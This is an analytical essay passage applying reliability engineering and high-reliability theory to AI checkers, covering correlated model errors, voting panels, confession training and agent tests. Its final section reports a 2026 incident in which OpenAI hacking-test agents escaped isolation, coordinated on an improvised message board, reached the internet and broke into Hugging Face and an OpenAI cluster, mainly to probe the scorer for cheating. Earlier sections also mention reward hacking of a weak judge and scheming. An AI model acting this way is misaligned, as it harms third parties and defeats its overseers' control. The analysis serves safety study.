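The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every channel, when a third channel might sometimes survive. Engineers also often have to estimate β by judgement. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives values of 0.5 to 5 percent for signal-processing units and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the parts that carry out the response. An older checklist goes up to 30 percent for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the standard's scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

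They also list the conditions that let one cause affect several channels, including shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. Copies of one model share their design and software, and they also share procedures if they get the same instructions. In its risk models, the NRC groups similar components that are likely to fail from the same cause, and copies of a model would be an obvious candidate for such a group.

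### How often different models make the same mistake

A company can avoid using copies by having a model from another developer do the checking. How much this helps depends on how often different models fail on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

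Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because exam writers choose wrong answers to be tempting. Some of the agreement also comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on the same wrong answer, but six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Such faults explain only a little of the overlap in the study of estimates. Its team flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the average error by about 5 percent.

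The figures from Kim and colleagues show how often two models agree when both have failed, but β depends on how often they fail together, so these figures are not values of β either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority judgement of 100 people. On average, each model was wrong on about 325 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51, so about 16 percent of an average model's errors were on pairs that every other model also got wrong. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair.

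Kohli also calculated how many independent judges this panel was equivalent to. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best member was right more often than the panel. The models' unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven, so a company that called in a person only when its checkers disagreed would miss those errors.

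The same formula shows that copies of one model provide less independent information than different models do. In the study of estimates, answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent answers. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them are worth only 1.1.

People's mistakes overlap less than AI models' do. Kohli's effective number for human judges was 5.8 on the main set of questions, though this comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answer. Forecasting avoids that problem because the outcome determines the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average error correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A company that replaces human reviewers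 with AI may therefore get reviewers who are individually better but more likely to miss the same errors.

### When voting helps

Voting among models sometimes works well. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, then compared three ways of choosing among them. The model chose correctly on 9 problems when it scored its own solutions. Taking its most common answer was correct on 11. A panel of four models from different developers, each of which solved the problem without seeing the others' work, chose correctly on 17, the most that the twelve solutions allowed. Thirty problems is a small test, but the panel also did better than both other methods on a separate set of 674 olympiad problems.

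The advantage was much smaller on science questions, and could have been chance. Liu's explanation is that the models' wrong answers scatter in mathematics, so the right answer can win with only a few votes, while in other subjects the models more often share a misconception. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 3 percent of the science questions and 14 percent of a set of general questions with up to ten options each, but to none of the competition problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

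Many decisions in a plant are more like the legal problems than the mathematics problems. For example, the question of whether to keep the injection pumps running has only two answers, so any two checkers that get it wrong will give the same wrong answer.

Combining the votes is another step that can fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the hazard warnings. On chemicals with more than one warning, the best model made no mistakes in 70 attempts, the second made 7 in 69 and the weakest made 30 in 70. A majority vote made one mistake in 70. Voting protected users against choosing a bad model, but those who knew which model was best would have gained nothing from it. The team calculated that if the program counting the votes failed 5 percent of the time, the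 vote would lose most of its advantage over the second model. These figures are rough because the study covered only nine chemicals, and the team assumed values for the share of common-cause failures instead of measuring it.

### What makes checks more independent

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors only modestly. In the larger data set of Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. An average pair that shared neither would still agree about 40 percent of the time, three times the random rate. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. If this trend continues, adding a second checker will become less useful as individual checkers improve. The study of estimates,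 however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot easily choose models that learned from different material. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to detect differences from the models' writing. They combined answers from two models in one file and compressed it. The file shrinks more if the answers follow similar patterns. They compared 38 models, then checked how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. After a correction for chance, the pairs that wrote most differently shared about half as many errors as the pairs that wrote most alike (0.086 compared with 0.167). The relationship was weak after controlling for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, but it had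 the same direction on all ten tests. This is a correlation, though a company could use the method to choose between possible checkers.

Even very different models will fail together if they rely on the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes, shared measurements and common tools as examples. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that when agents work in sequence and an early one passes on a wrong result in the right format, copying the last agent three times does not help, because all three copies receive the same mistake. At Three Mile Island, adding any number of AI checkers would not have corrected the misleading valve light, but a temperature sensor they could trust might have.

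A check that does not use AI avoids misconceptions that models share. An automatic limit on a firm's total position, like the one Knight Capital lacked, shares no training data with a language model. It can still share physical equipment with the system it protects. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors connected to a pipe at the same point, which both fail if solids block the connection. A simple limit also guards only against dangers somebody anticipated. Some industries avoid mixing kinds of equipment because the added complexity leads to maintenance mistakes. The studies of language models compare them only with one another or with people, so they do not show how much a non-AI check would reduce shared errors.

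A company could still use copies to do the work and something else to check it. The copies would share a policy, which might ease Perrow's dilemma, and they would not have to catch one another's mistakes.

### When more guards bring less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. His three reasons apply to AI checkers to different degrees.

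In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Sagan writes that extra components "can inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error". Each additional guard, for example, might secretly be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty matters much less, and a larger force can make sure that nobody is ever alone with anything dangerous. This reply does not apply to twenty copies of a model, because if one copy has a flaw that makes it approve a dangerous command, the other nineteen have it too. AI checkers also add new interactions, for example through the program that counts their votes and the permissions that let them stop a process.

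The second reason is shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert. Sagan illustrated this with a single guard who is 75 percent effective, and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on the assumption. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, the force reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. Nobody had published data that could establish which assumption was more accurate.

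Shirking probably applies least to AI checkers. A human guard may relax because constant watching is tiring, but software doesn't tire. Designers can also run each checker without telling it that others exist. A model might check less carefully if its instructions mentioned other checkers, but researchers could test this fairly cheaply. The people who supervise the checkers are more likely to shirk, because a reviewer who sees that three models have approved a change has little reason to read it closely.

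Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people feel safer and so take greater risks. Because this depends on the owner rather than the checkers, it applies fully when the checkers are AIs. An owner who thinks that three checkers fail independently, each once in a hundred uses, will expect all three to fail together once in a million uses. Under the beta-factor model with β = 0.1, they will fail together about once in a thousand uses. An owner who cut the plant's stock or staff because of the first figure would be relying on a failure rate a thousand times lower than the real one.

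Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in practice. Bunn wanted to measure the effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged to test their guards.

Companies can test AI checkers in the same way and far more often, by planting known errors and counting how many get past all the checkers. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one error in a thousand gets past them all, they would need to plant about 3,000 errors and have at least one checker catch each of them. The result would hold only for errors like the ones planted, which cannot include failures nobody has thought of.

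## Whether AI systems could carry out high-reliability practices

Planted errors can show whether AI checkers catch mistakes that someone has foreseen. High-reliability organizations also prepare for mistakes that no one has foreseen, using the five practices that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified. Some of these practices might be easier for AI systems than for people, because software doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. Tests of recent models provide some evidence about whether this is true, though researchers designed most of these tests for other purposes.

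### Proposals to build the practices into AI

Dietterich suggested in 2018 that researchers build all five practices into AI systems. In his proposal, an AI system continuously checks its own behaviour, the people it works with and its surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unintended side effects. Engineers build it from several different models, so an error in one matters less. It plans as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy, and it tracks what it and its human colleagues are each good at, so that it can send a problem to the right person.

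He also wants the AI to watch the human organization for signs of trouble such as overconfidence, complacency and falling attention, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them, much as a junior sailor can on a flight deck. But he gives no method for detecting complacency, and even a good detector would raise many false alarms if dangerous complacency is rare. Suppose it affects 10 of a plant's 1,000 shifts. An AI that detects 90 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other shifts will halt work correctly 9 times and needlessly about 50 times. On an aircraft carrier, a needless halt usually means that a pilot flies around again, but at a plant where stopping is expensive, managers might soon take away the AI's power to halt work.

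Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, turn the five practices into design changes for AI agents that write code. They warn that agents cannot simply copy the structure of a human organization, because agents have different weaknesses. They have not tested their design changes, but they do define what would count as success. An organizational principle *H* is constructive if it gives a system *S* better average performance *R*, over a set of tasks, than a baseline principle *H*₀:

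E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

An average success rate is a poor test of high reliability because it can hide a rare disaster. If a new principle raises the number of successful tasks from 900 to 950 in a thousand, the average improves even if one of the 50 failures destroys the company's records. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99 percent of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

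### Admitting mistakes and doubting success

Preoccupation with failure depends on people reporting their mistakes. People may stay silent if they expect punishment, so it mattered that the Navy commended the sailor who reported a lost tool. An AI model has no reputation to protect, but it can still learn to make a failed answer look like a success, because developers reward it during training for answers that look correct.

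OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when asked for one after its answer. The confession lists everything the answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession without affecting the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had failed.

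In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. The model therefore failed to report about 9 percent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

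In another experiment, the researchers deliberately scored the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so its answers seemed to improve but became less accurate. Its confessions became more honest, even though the same judge scored them, and by the end of training it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. The company was testing its own method on a small scale, and calls the work a proof of concept.

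Almost all the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. This is good evidence of honesty, but preoccupation with failure is also supposed to uncover mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ten minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, operators confessing honestly would have said that they were following their training and preventing the pressurizer from filling.

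An AI that can't identify its mistake might still indicate that an answer is doubtful. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models improved more consistently at calibration (how well their confidence matches their success rate) than at discrimination (how well their confidence separates successes from failures). An agent that reports 80 percent confidence in every task and succeeds at 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

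Faulty tests can also make an agent seem overconfident. Of the 50 original airline customer-service tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When the team excluded them, calibration improved markedly, because the tests no longer penalized agents for being confident in correct answers. The agents also rated their confidence only after they had finished a task, whereas a plant operator would need the AI to express its doubts before it opened a valve.

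Xian and colleagues propose reserving the highest reward for coding agents for code that runs successfully from beginning to end, and reducing or dropping the rewards for individual steps. This would stop agents from earning rewards for pieces of work that never fit together. But it would also reward a program that worked by luck as much as one that worked by design. High-reliability organizations treat near misses as warnings, so a closer imitation of them would reward agents for reporting what nearly went wrong.

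### Noticing the unfamiliar case

A capable AI could list a dozen possible causes of a strange reading in seconds, while a tired crew might stop at the first. This should help with reluctance to simplify, the practice of keeping several explanations in mind. But the AI might not consider the right explanation at all.

*High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) argues that the "frame problem" from AI research is a basic limitation of software in carrying out high-reliability practices. It describes this problem as the impossibility of preparing a program for situations that its rules do not cover. A program works within the frame its developers gave it and cannot detect that the frame no longer fits. People also get stuck in familiar ways of thinking, but they can at least in principle step outside them.

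Their evidence comes from F-Secure, a Finnish company whose software protects computers from malware (harmful software). Malware writers change their programs so that existing detection rules won't match them. For example, they may hide code in a picture that looks unchanged. F-Secure therefore includes another company's detection engine in its product to get a second interpretation, and its analysts run suspicious files to see what they do. The researchers watched one sample download different infections depending on the computer it was on.

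Salovaara and colleagues did not think that machine learning solved the problem, because the available data and the goal still limit what a system can learn. They thought that reluctance to simplify would require an AI that could form new concepts in unexpected situations, which did not exist in 2019. That part of their argument is now dated, because today's language models can discuss situations that no programmer wrote a rule for and can suggest new rules. But a model still depends on its instruments and on what it has learned, and it can persist with a wrong explanation, as Khanal and colleagues suspected their agents did. Today's systems can handle more situations than those of 2019, though their limits are harder to locate because nobody has written them down as rules.

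The tests by Rabanser and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on reluctance to simplify. Many agents did worse when the team reworded their instructions, but most coped with changes to details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Both tests measure whether an agent responds consistently when the same situation is presented differently. Reluctance to simplify instead requires noticing when a situation that looks the same is actually different. A test of this ability would keep the instructions and readings ordinary but change one fact so that the usual response is wrong. For example, an indicator light might show only that a command was sent, not that it was carried out.

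For this practice, Xian and colleagues want coding agents to run an operation and see the result before committing to it, rather than assume what it will do. F-Secure's analysts do much the same when they run a suspicious file. The approach suits software because an agent can work on a copy. An agent that manages a reactor can try an action only in a simulation, which includes only the interactions its designers knew about.

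### Keeping track of a long task

Sensitivity to operations would require an AI manager to know the plant's current condition after hundreds of actions, some of them taken by people. It can read every instrument and log at once, which no crew can do. But a log of commands records only what the AI tried to do. An agent that records a valve as closed because it sent the command to close it repeats the design error of the valve light at Three Mile Island, which indicated the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

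Long tasks make these practices harder to carry out. Xian and colleagues cite research in which models became less sensitive to context over long inputs and agents lost track of their own earlier steps. People forget things too, but a shift supervisor can usually look around the control room to remember what was going on, whereas an agent has only its notes and whatever it decides to check again.

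Two results from Rabanser and colleagues bear on how well agents track the state of a task, although neither measures this directly. When agents repeated a task, they chose similar kinds of action but varied more in the order. This variation could matter in a tightly coupled process, though it may matter little when an agent is looking up facts. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The team attributes this to difficulty with exact calculations, but an agent that had lost track of a booking could make the same mistake.

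A more direct test would be to interrupt an agent in the middle of a long task, ask it to describe the current state of the whole system, and compare its answer with the facts. Testers could also change something without telling the agent, as a maintenance crew might, and measure how long it took to notice.

F-Secure's analysts had a similar problem, because most of what they knew about new infections came from the software that was supposed to detect them. If malware got past the software without visible effects, the software's reports would look normal. The company therefore invited customers to report problems through a web form. It also kept a live map of detections around the world. One analyst said that a sudden jump on the map meant either a massive infection or a false alarm, and somebody had to find out which. An AI-managed plant would likewise need sources of information that don't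 pass through the AI.

In the version by Xian and colleagues, several agents examine critical parts of the code together, for example by debating them. This might catch mistakes, but it seems closer to reluctance to simplify than to sensitivity to operations. Agents that share the same outdated picture of a system will not update it by debating. Xian and colleagues warn that debate among agents can create an echo chamber.

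### Recovering from failure

Software has clear advantages in recovery. A company can start extra copies of a model quickly and send a repair to every site at once. F-Secure's analysts, for example, updated detection rules several times a day. When they had no complete solution to a new kind of attack, they could send out a rule that recognized one particular file. This protected some customers and created slack during the emergency while the analysts worked on a better rule.

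The same speed can spread a bad repair. An F-Secure analyst described the worst case as a rule that blocked google.com for customers. In another incident, a faulty rule produced false alarms for 70 or 80 users, which the company considered a lot. F-Secure tests new rules before releasing them, and sometimes runs a rule in a trial mode that reports what it finds without blocking anything.

Tests by Rabanser and colleagues provide some evidence on recovery, because most agents handled faulty tools well. The team introduced faults such as failed logins and timed-out requests with a probability of 20 percent. Retrying may explain much of the agents' success. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

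Faults like these are usually easy to detect, which makes them easier to handle than a sensor that returns a believable but wrong number. Retrying can also do harm. For example, a payment request that times out may still have gone through, so a second attempt could pay the bill twice. The tests also left out the case that worries Hochstein, in which an agent has damaged the system by trying to repair it. A test of that would have to let an agent's own mistake change the system, then check whether the agent repaired the damage, called for help, or made things worse.

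Xian and colleagues propose a separate agent whose only job is to find and fix bugs. This adds slack, but if that agent is a copy of the one that wrote the code, it may miss the same bugs.

### Yielding to the expert

Deference to expertise requires an AI to defer to a junior technician who has seen a leak over a manager who keeps insisting there isn't one. Having no rank to defend might help an AI do this. However, OpenAI reports that models can become overly agreeable when developers train them too strongly on what people prefer, and such a model may give way to whoever insists the most.

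Groups of models have a different weakness. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied self-organizing teams of language models whose members had different levels of expertise. The teams fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3 to 41.1 percent, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The members compromised instead of adopting the expert's view, and larger teams did this more. But compromising also made the teams harder to mislead with hostile input.

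Averaging shows how one habit can have both effects. Suppose a team estimates a temperature by averaging its members' answers. The table gives the team's error in degrees for two cases. In the first, one expert is right and everyone else is 10 degrees too high. In the second, one saboteur is 10 degrees too high and everyone else is right.

| Team size | One expert, the rest wrong | One saboteur, the rest right |
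|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

This is only an illustration, because the language models talked to each other instead of calculating an average. But no fixed weighting of the members' answers works well in both situations. The team has to judge who knows best, as an aircraft carrier crew does when authority shifts during an emergency. The crew has an advantage because it has worked with the expert for months.

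Some evidence suggests that agents can resist pressure from people. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke some customer-service rules less often, including one against letting customers talk them out of the airline's policies. However, another language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Refusing a customer is also easier than choosing between two engineers who disagree, because the policy already determines what the agent should do.

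Xian and colleagues would let a junior agent disobey the agent in charge, through negotiation, if a task is unsafe or the junior agent lacks the tools for it. This would help when the junior agent sees something the agent in charge has missed. But an agent with a general right to disobey can also disobey for bad reasons. On aircraft carriers, junior sailors have the narrower right to stop work, and a designer could give agents only that right wherever stopping is safe.

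### Can training replace culture?

People on an aircraft carrier learn the practices from one another, and the habits persist as crew members leave and are replaced. A company could try to get the same result by training one model and copying it. If a simulated emergency takes ten minutes, the model could rehearse 144,000 of them in a day on 1,000 computers running day and night, more than any crew could manage in a career. The company could also give every copy the lesson from an accident at once, without waiting for veterans to pass it on.

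More rehearsals help only if the simulation and its scoring are good. Perrow objected that trainers cannot simulate every combination of failures. This applies to AI too, though an AI could practise far more of them. In the experiment with the weak judge, the model learned in training to satisfy the judge at the expense of accuracy. An AI that rehearsed emergencies under a flawed score might similarly learn to make its control panel look normal even when the system was failing.

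Good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to real operation. Rabanser and colleagues mention a chatbot that New York City's government offered to businesses, which advised them to break the law. They say its developers, like those of other agents that failed in use, had judged it capable beforehand. AI systems can also behave worse in tests than in use. OpenAI says it has seen the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour, such as scheming, only in tests designed to provoke them. Both good and bad test results are therefore uncertain evidence of how an AI will behave in operation. Human drills have this weakness too, but a carrier crew trains on the ship it will operate, under officers who will be there in a real emergency.

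Culture also affects what happens after somebody reports a problem. Managers in a high-reliability organization thank the person and delay the work, even if the delay is expensive. Training a model to confess does not make its owner read the confessions or stop a production line because of one. If checks cost money and find nothing for a year, the owner has a reason to cut them, as the Navy did when it shortened a carrier's preparation period. Cutting them may also be easier with AI, because the owner might need only to change the system's instructions or replace the model. A captain who wanted the crew to stop reporting small problems would have to overcome the habits of thousands of people, some of whom would object.

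Training can substitute for the part of culture that shapes how each operator behaves, if the tests resemble the real work closely enough, but not for the part that shapes how the owner responds.

### A reliable organization around unreliable software

An organization can follow the five practices even if its software does not. At F-Secure, software on customers' computers did the basic malware detection, and the company handled more than a million threats on a typical day. Salovaara and colleagues call this software "mindless" because it only followed rules. Two layers of mostly human work surrounded it. One group of analysts corrected the rules when they failed. Another looked for threats that the rules did not yet cover, for example by setting up vulnerable servers as bait and exchanging malware samples with competitors.

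At F-Secure, the analysts who first received a problem passed it on if they could not solve it in one or two hours. The company did this partly to give difficult cases more time, whereas many organizations pass problems upwards to get a faster decision. After a serious case, staff had to investigate the underlying cause. Automatic tests checked the analysts' new rules, so the software also protected the company from its analysts' mistakes.

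Salovaara and colleagues conclude that F-Secure as a whole followed all five practices, although its core software followed none. They based this on interviews with staff F-Secure's managers helped them find, and on watching two analysts for half a day each. An independent evaluator had rated F-Secure's protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s. But the research covered one successful company, so it has the same weakness as the Berkeley studies. F-Secure can also learn from infections on customers' computers, but a nuclear plant cannot wait for a meltdown before correcting its rules.

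The arrangement is efficient, but it also gives the response staff less practice in dealing with new problems. When asked how these staff learned from the cases they had passed on, one F-Secure analyst answered that they didn't need to, because the new rule would prevent the problem from coming back. Salovaara and colleagues also cite Butler and Gray's argument that unreliable software can keep an organization alert, because its failures remind people to check the results. A very dependable AI manager would remove those reminders, much as Bainbridge feared.

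On the morning Knight Capital collapsed, its software sent emails about the fault before trading began, but nobody acted on them. An AI that reported every near miss would not have protected the firm any better unless somebody had the job of reading its reports and the authority to delay trading.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the relationship between people and AI as one of delegation. Their research agenda cites both Perrow and the literature on high-reliability organizations. In their account, people who delegate to an AI need to be able to understand it, instruct it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail. The five practices would help with these to different degrees. Honest reports make an AI easier to understand, and deference to expertise makes it more likely to accept a correction. But people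 need to be able to regain control even if the AI has stopped reporting honestly or accepting corrections, so that ability can't depend on the AI following the practices.

The less people check an AI's work, the more reliable the AI needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of its failures, 2 percent of tasks go wrong instead of 10 percent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, and that they report and investigate incidents as the aviation industry does. They also warn that developers could learn to score well on such standards without making their agents more reliable, and that a good score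 could become an excuse for using an agent too soon.

At a large enough scale, people can check only what the AI sends them. If an AI handles a million cases a day and passes on one in a thousand, people receive 1,000 cases. At two hours each, that is a full day's work for 250 people. A company with 25 reviewers needs the AI to pass on only one case in ten thousand, and to choose the cases that most need review. Recent models have not reliably improved at this kind of discrimination.

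## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 under both theories

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. Perrow might say that those signs made sense only afterwards, while the Berkeley researchers would ask why nobody acted on them.

### What OpenAI saw and did

Most of the record comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026: a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can hack. It had left out some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, but the agents all fetched software from one shared service inside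 the company.

In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on this service. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

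Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. Over 5 and 6 July, staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and started a rebuilt version. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The rebuild had also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

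The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A separate alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

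OpenAI wrote this record itself and left out a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains no reasoning by employees, so readers cannot tell why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. OpenAI was also inconsistent about the early signals, writing in the summary that some "should have" triggered an earlier response but in the technical report that they "could have".

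### The case for a normal accident

In Perrow's terms, the shared service was a common-mode connection. OpenAI wanted the runs to be separate, but they all depended on the same software, and agents in one run could leave messages in it for agents in another.

The service was also partly a safeguard, because it let agents install software without contacting public websites directly, but the agents escaped through it. The tests had a safety purpose too, since OpenAI uses the results to decide which protections a model needs before release. Perrow collected similar cases in which a safety measure contributed to the accident.

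OpenAI's explanation also resembles Perrow's. The company blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying anyway, and messages from other agents drew them away from their work. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks usually waste only computing time, but here they gave persistent agents a reason to look for other methods, and the shared service let the agents pool what they found.

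The repair in early July also fits the theory. Staff recognized a familiar problem, an intruder in software, and dealt with it. They did not understand that the service connected runs that were meant to be separate, so the repair left the connection in place.

Tight coupling is much harder to find. Unlike the crew of a reactor, OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June and lost little except time and computing power. It also had nearly eight weeks between the first sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. Events moved faster after 8 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face in only three days, but stopping the tests would still have stopped the agents. This system belongs with the complex but loosely coupled ones on Perrow's chart.

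### The case for a failure of organization

The advice of 27 June is the strongest evidence for the high-reliability reading because stopping the run would have caused little disruption. OpenAI's on-call staff let it continue. On a flight deck, even a junior sailor would have had to stop work, although stopping is more disruptive there.

Information also did not reach the people who needed it. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders dealing with the compromised service did not know about it. Communication failed in a similar way before Three Mile Island, when Babcock and Wilcox never sent a warning.

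OpenAI also had monitoring software that checks the reasoning models write down as they work for signs of misconduct. The company ran it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although the company made this judgement after studying the incident in detail.

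Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Staff who run a test of hacking expect to see hacking, so they learn less from suspicious activity than they would elsewhere. It also matters how many similar alerts they had investigated and found harmless. Perrow defended the crew at Three Mile Island in much the same way. But the responders of 27 June had already traced the alert to its source, so they did not have to find the right warning among many.

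California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the organization. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he also claims OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

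If the figure is right, OpenAI often lost control of agents, even if the combination in July was new. The choice of explanation also has financial consequences, as it did for Babcock and Wilcox. California is seeking a $2,500 penalty from each of two defendants for every violation it proves, which gives a company in that position a reason to describe the event as rare and unexpected.

### Agents that looked for the gaps

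Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

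Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for material such as solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary.

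Agents realized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused and left the board, but more than 90 percent of 533 agents active there around the start of the attack soon joined.

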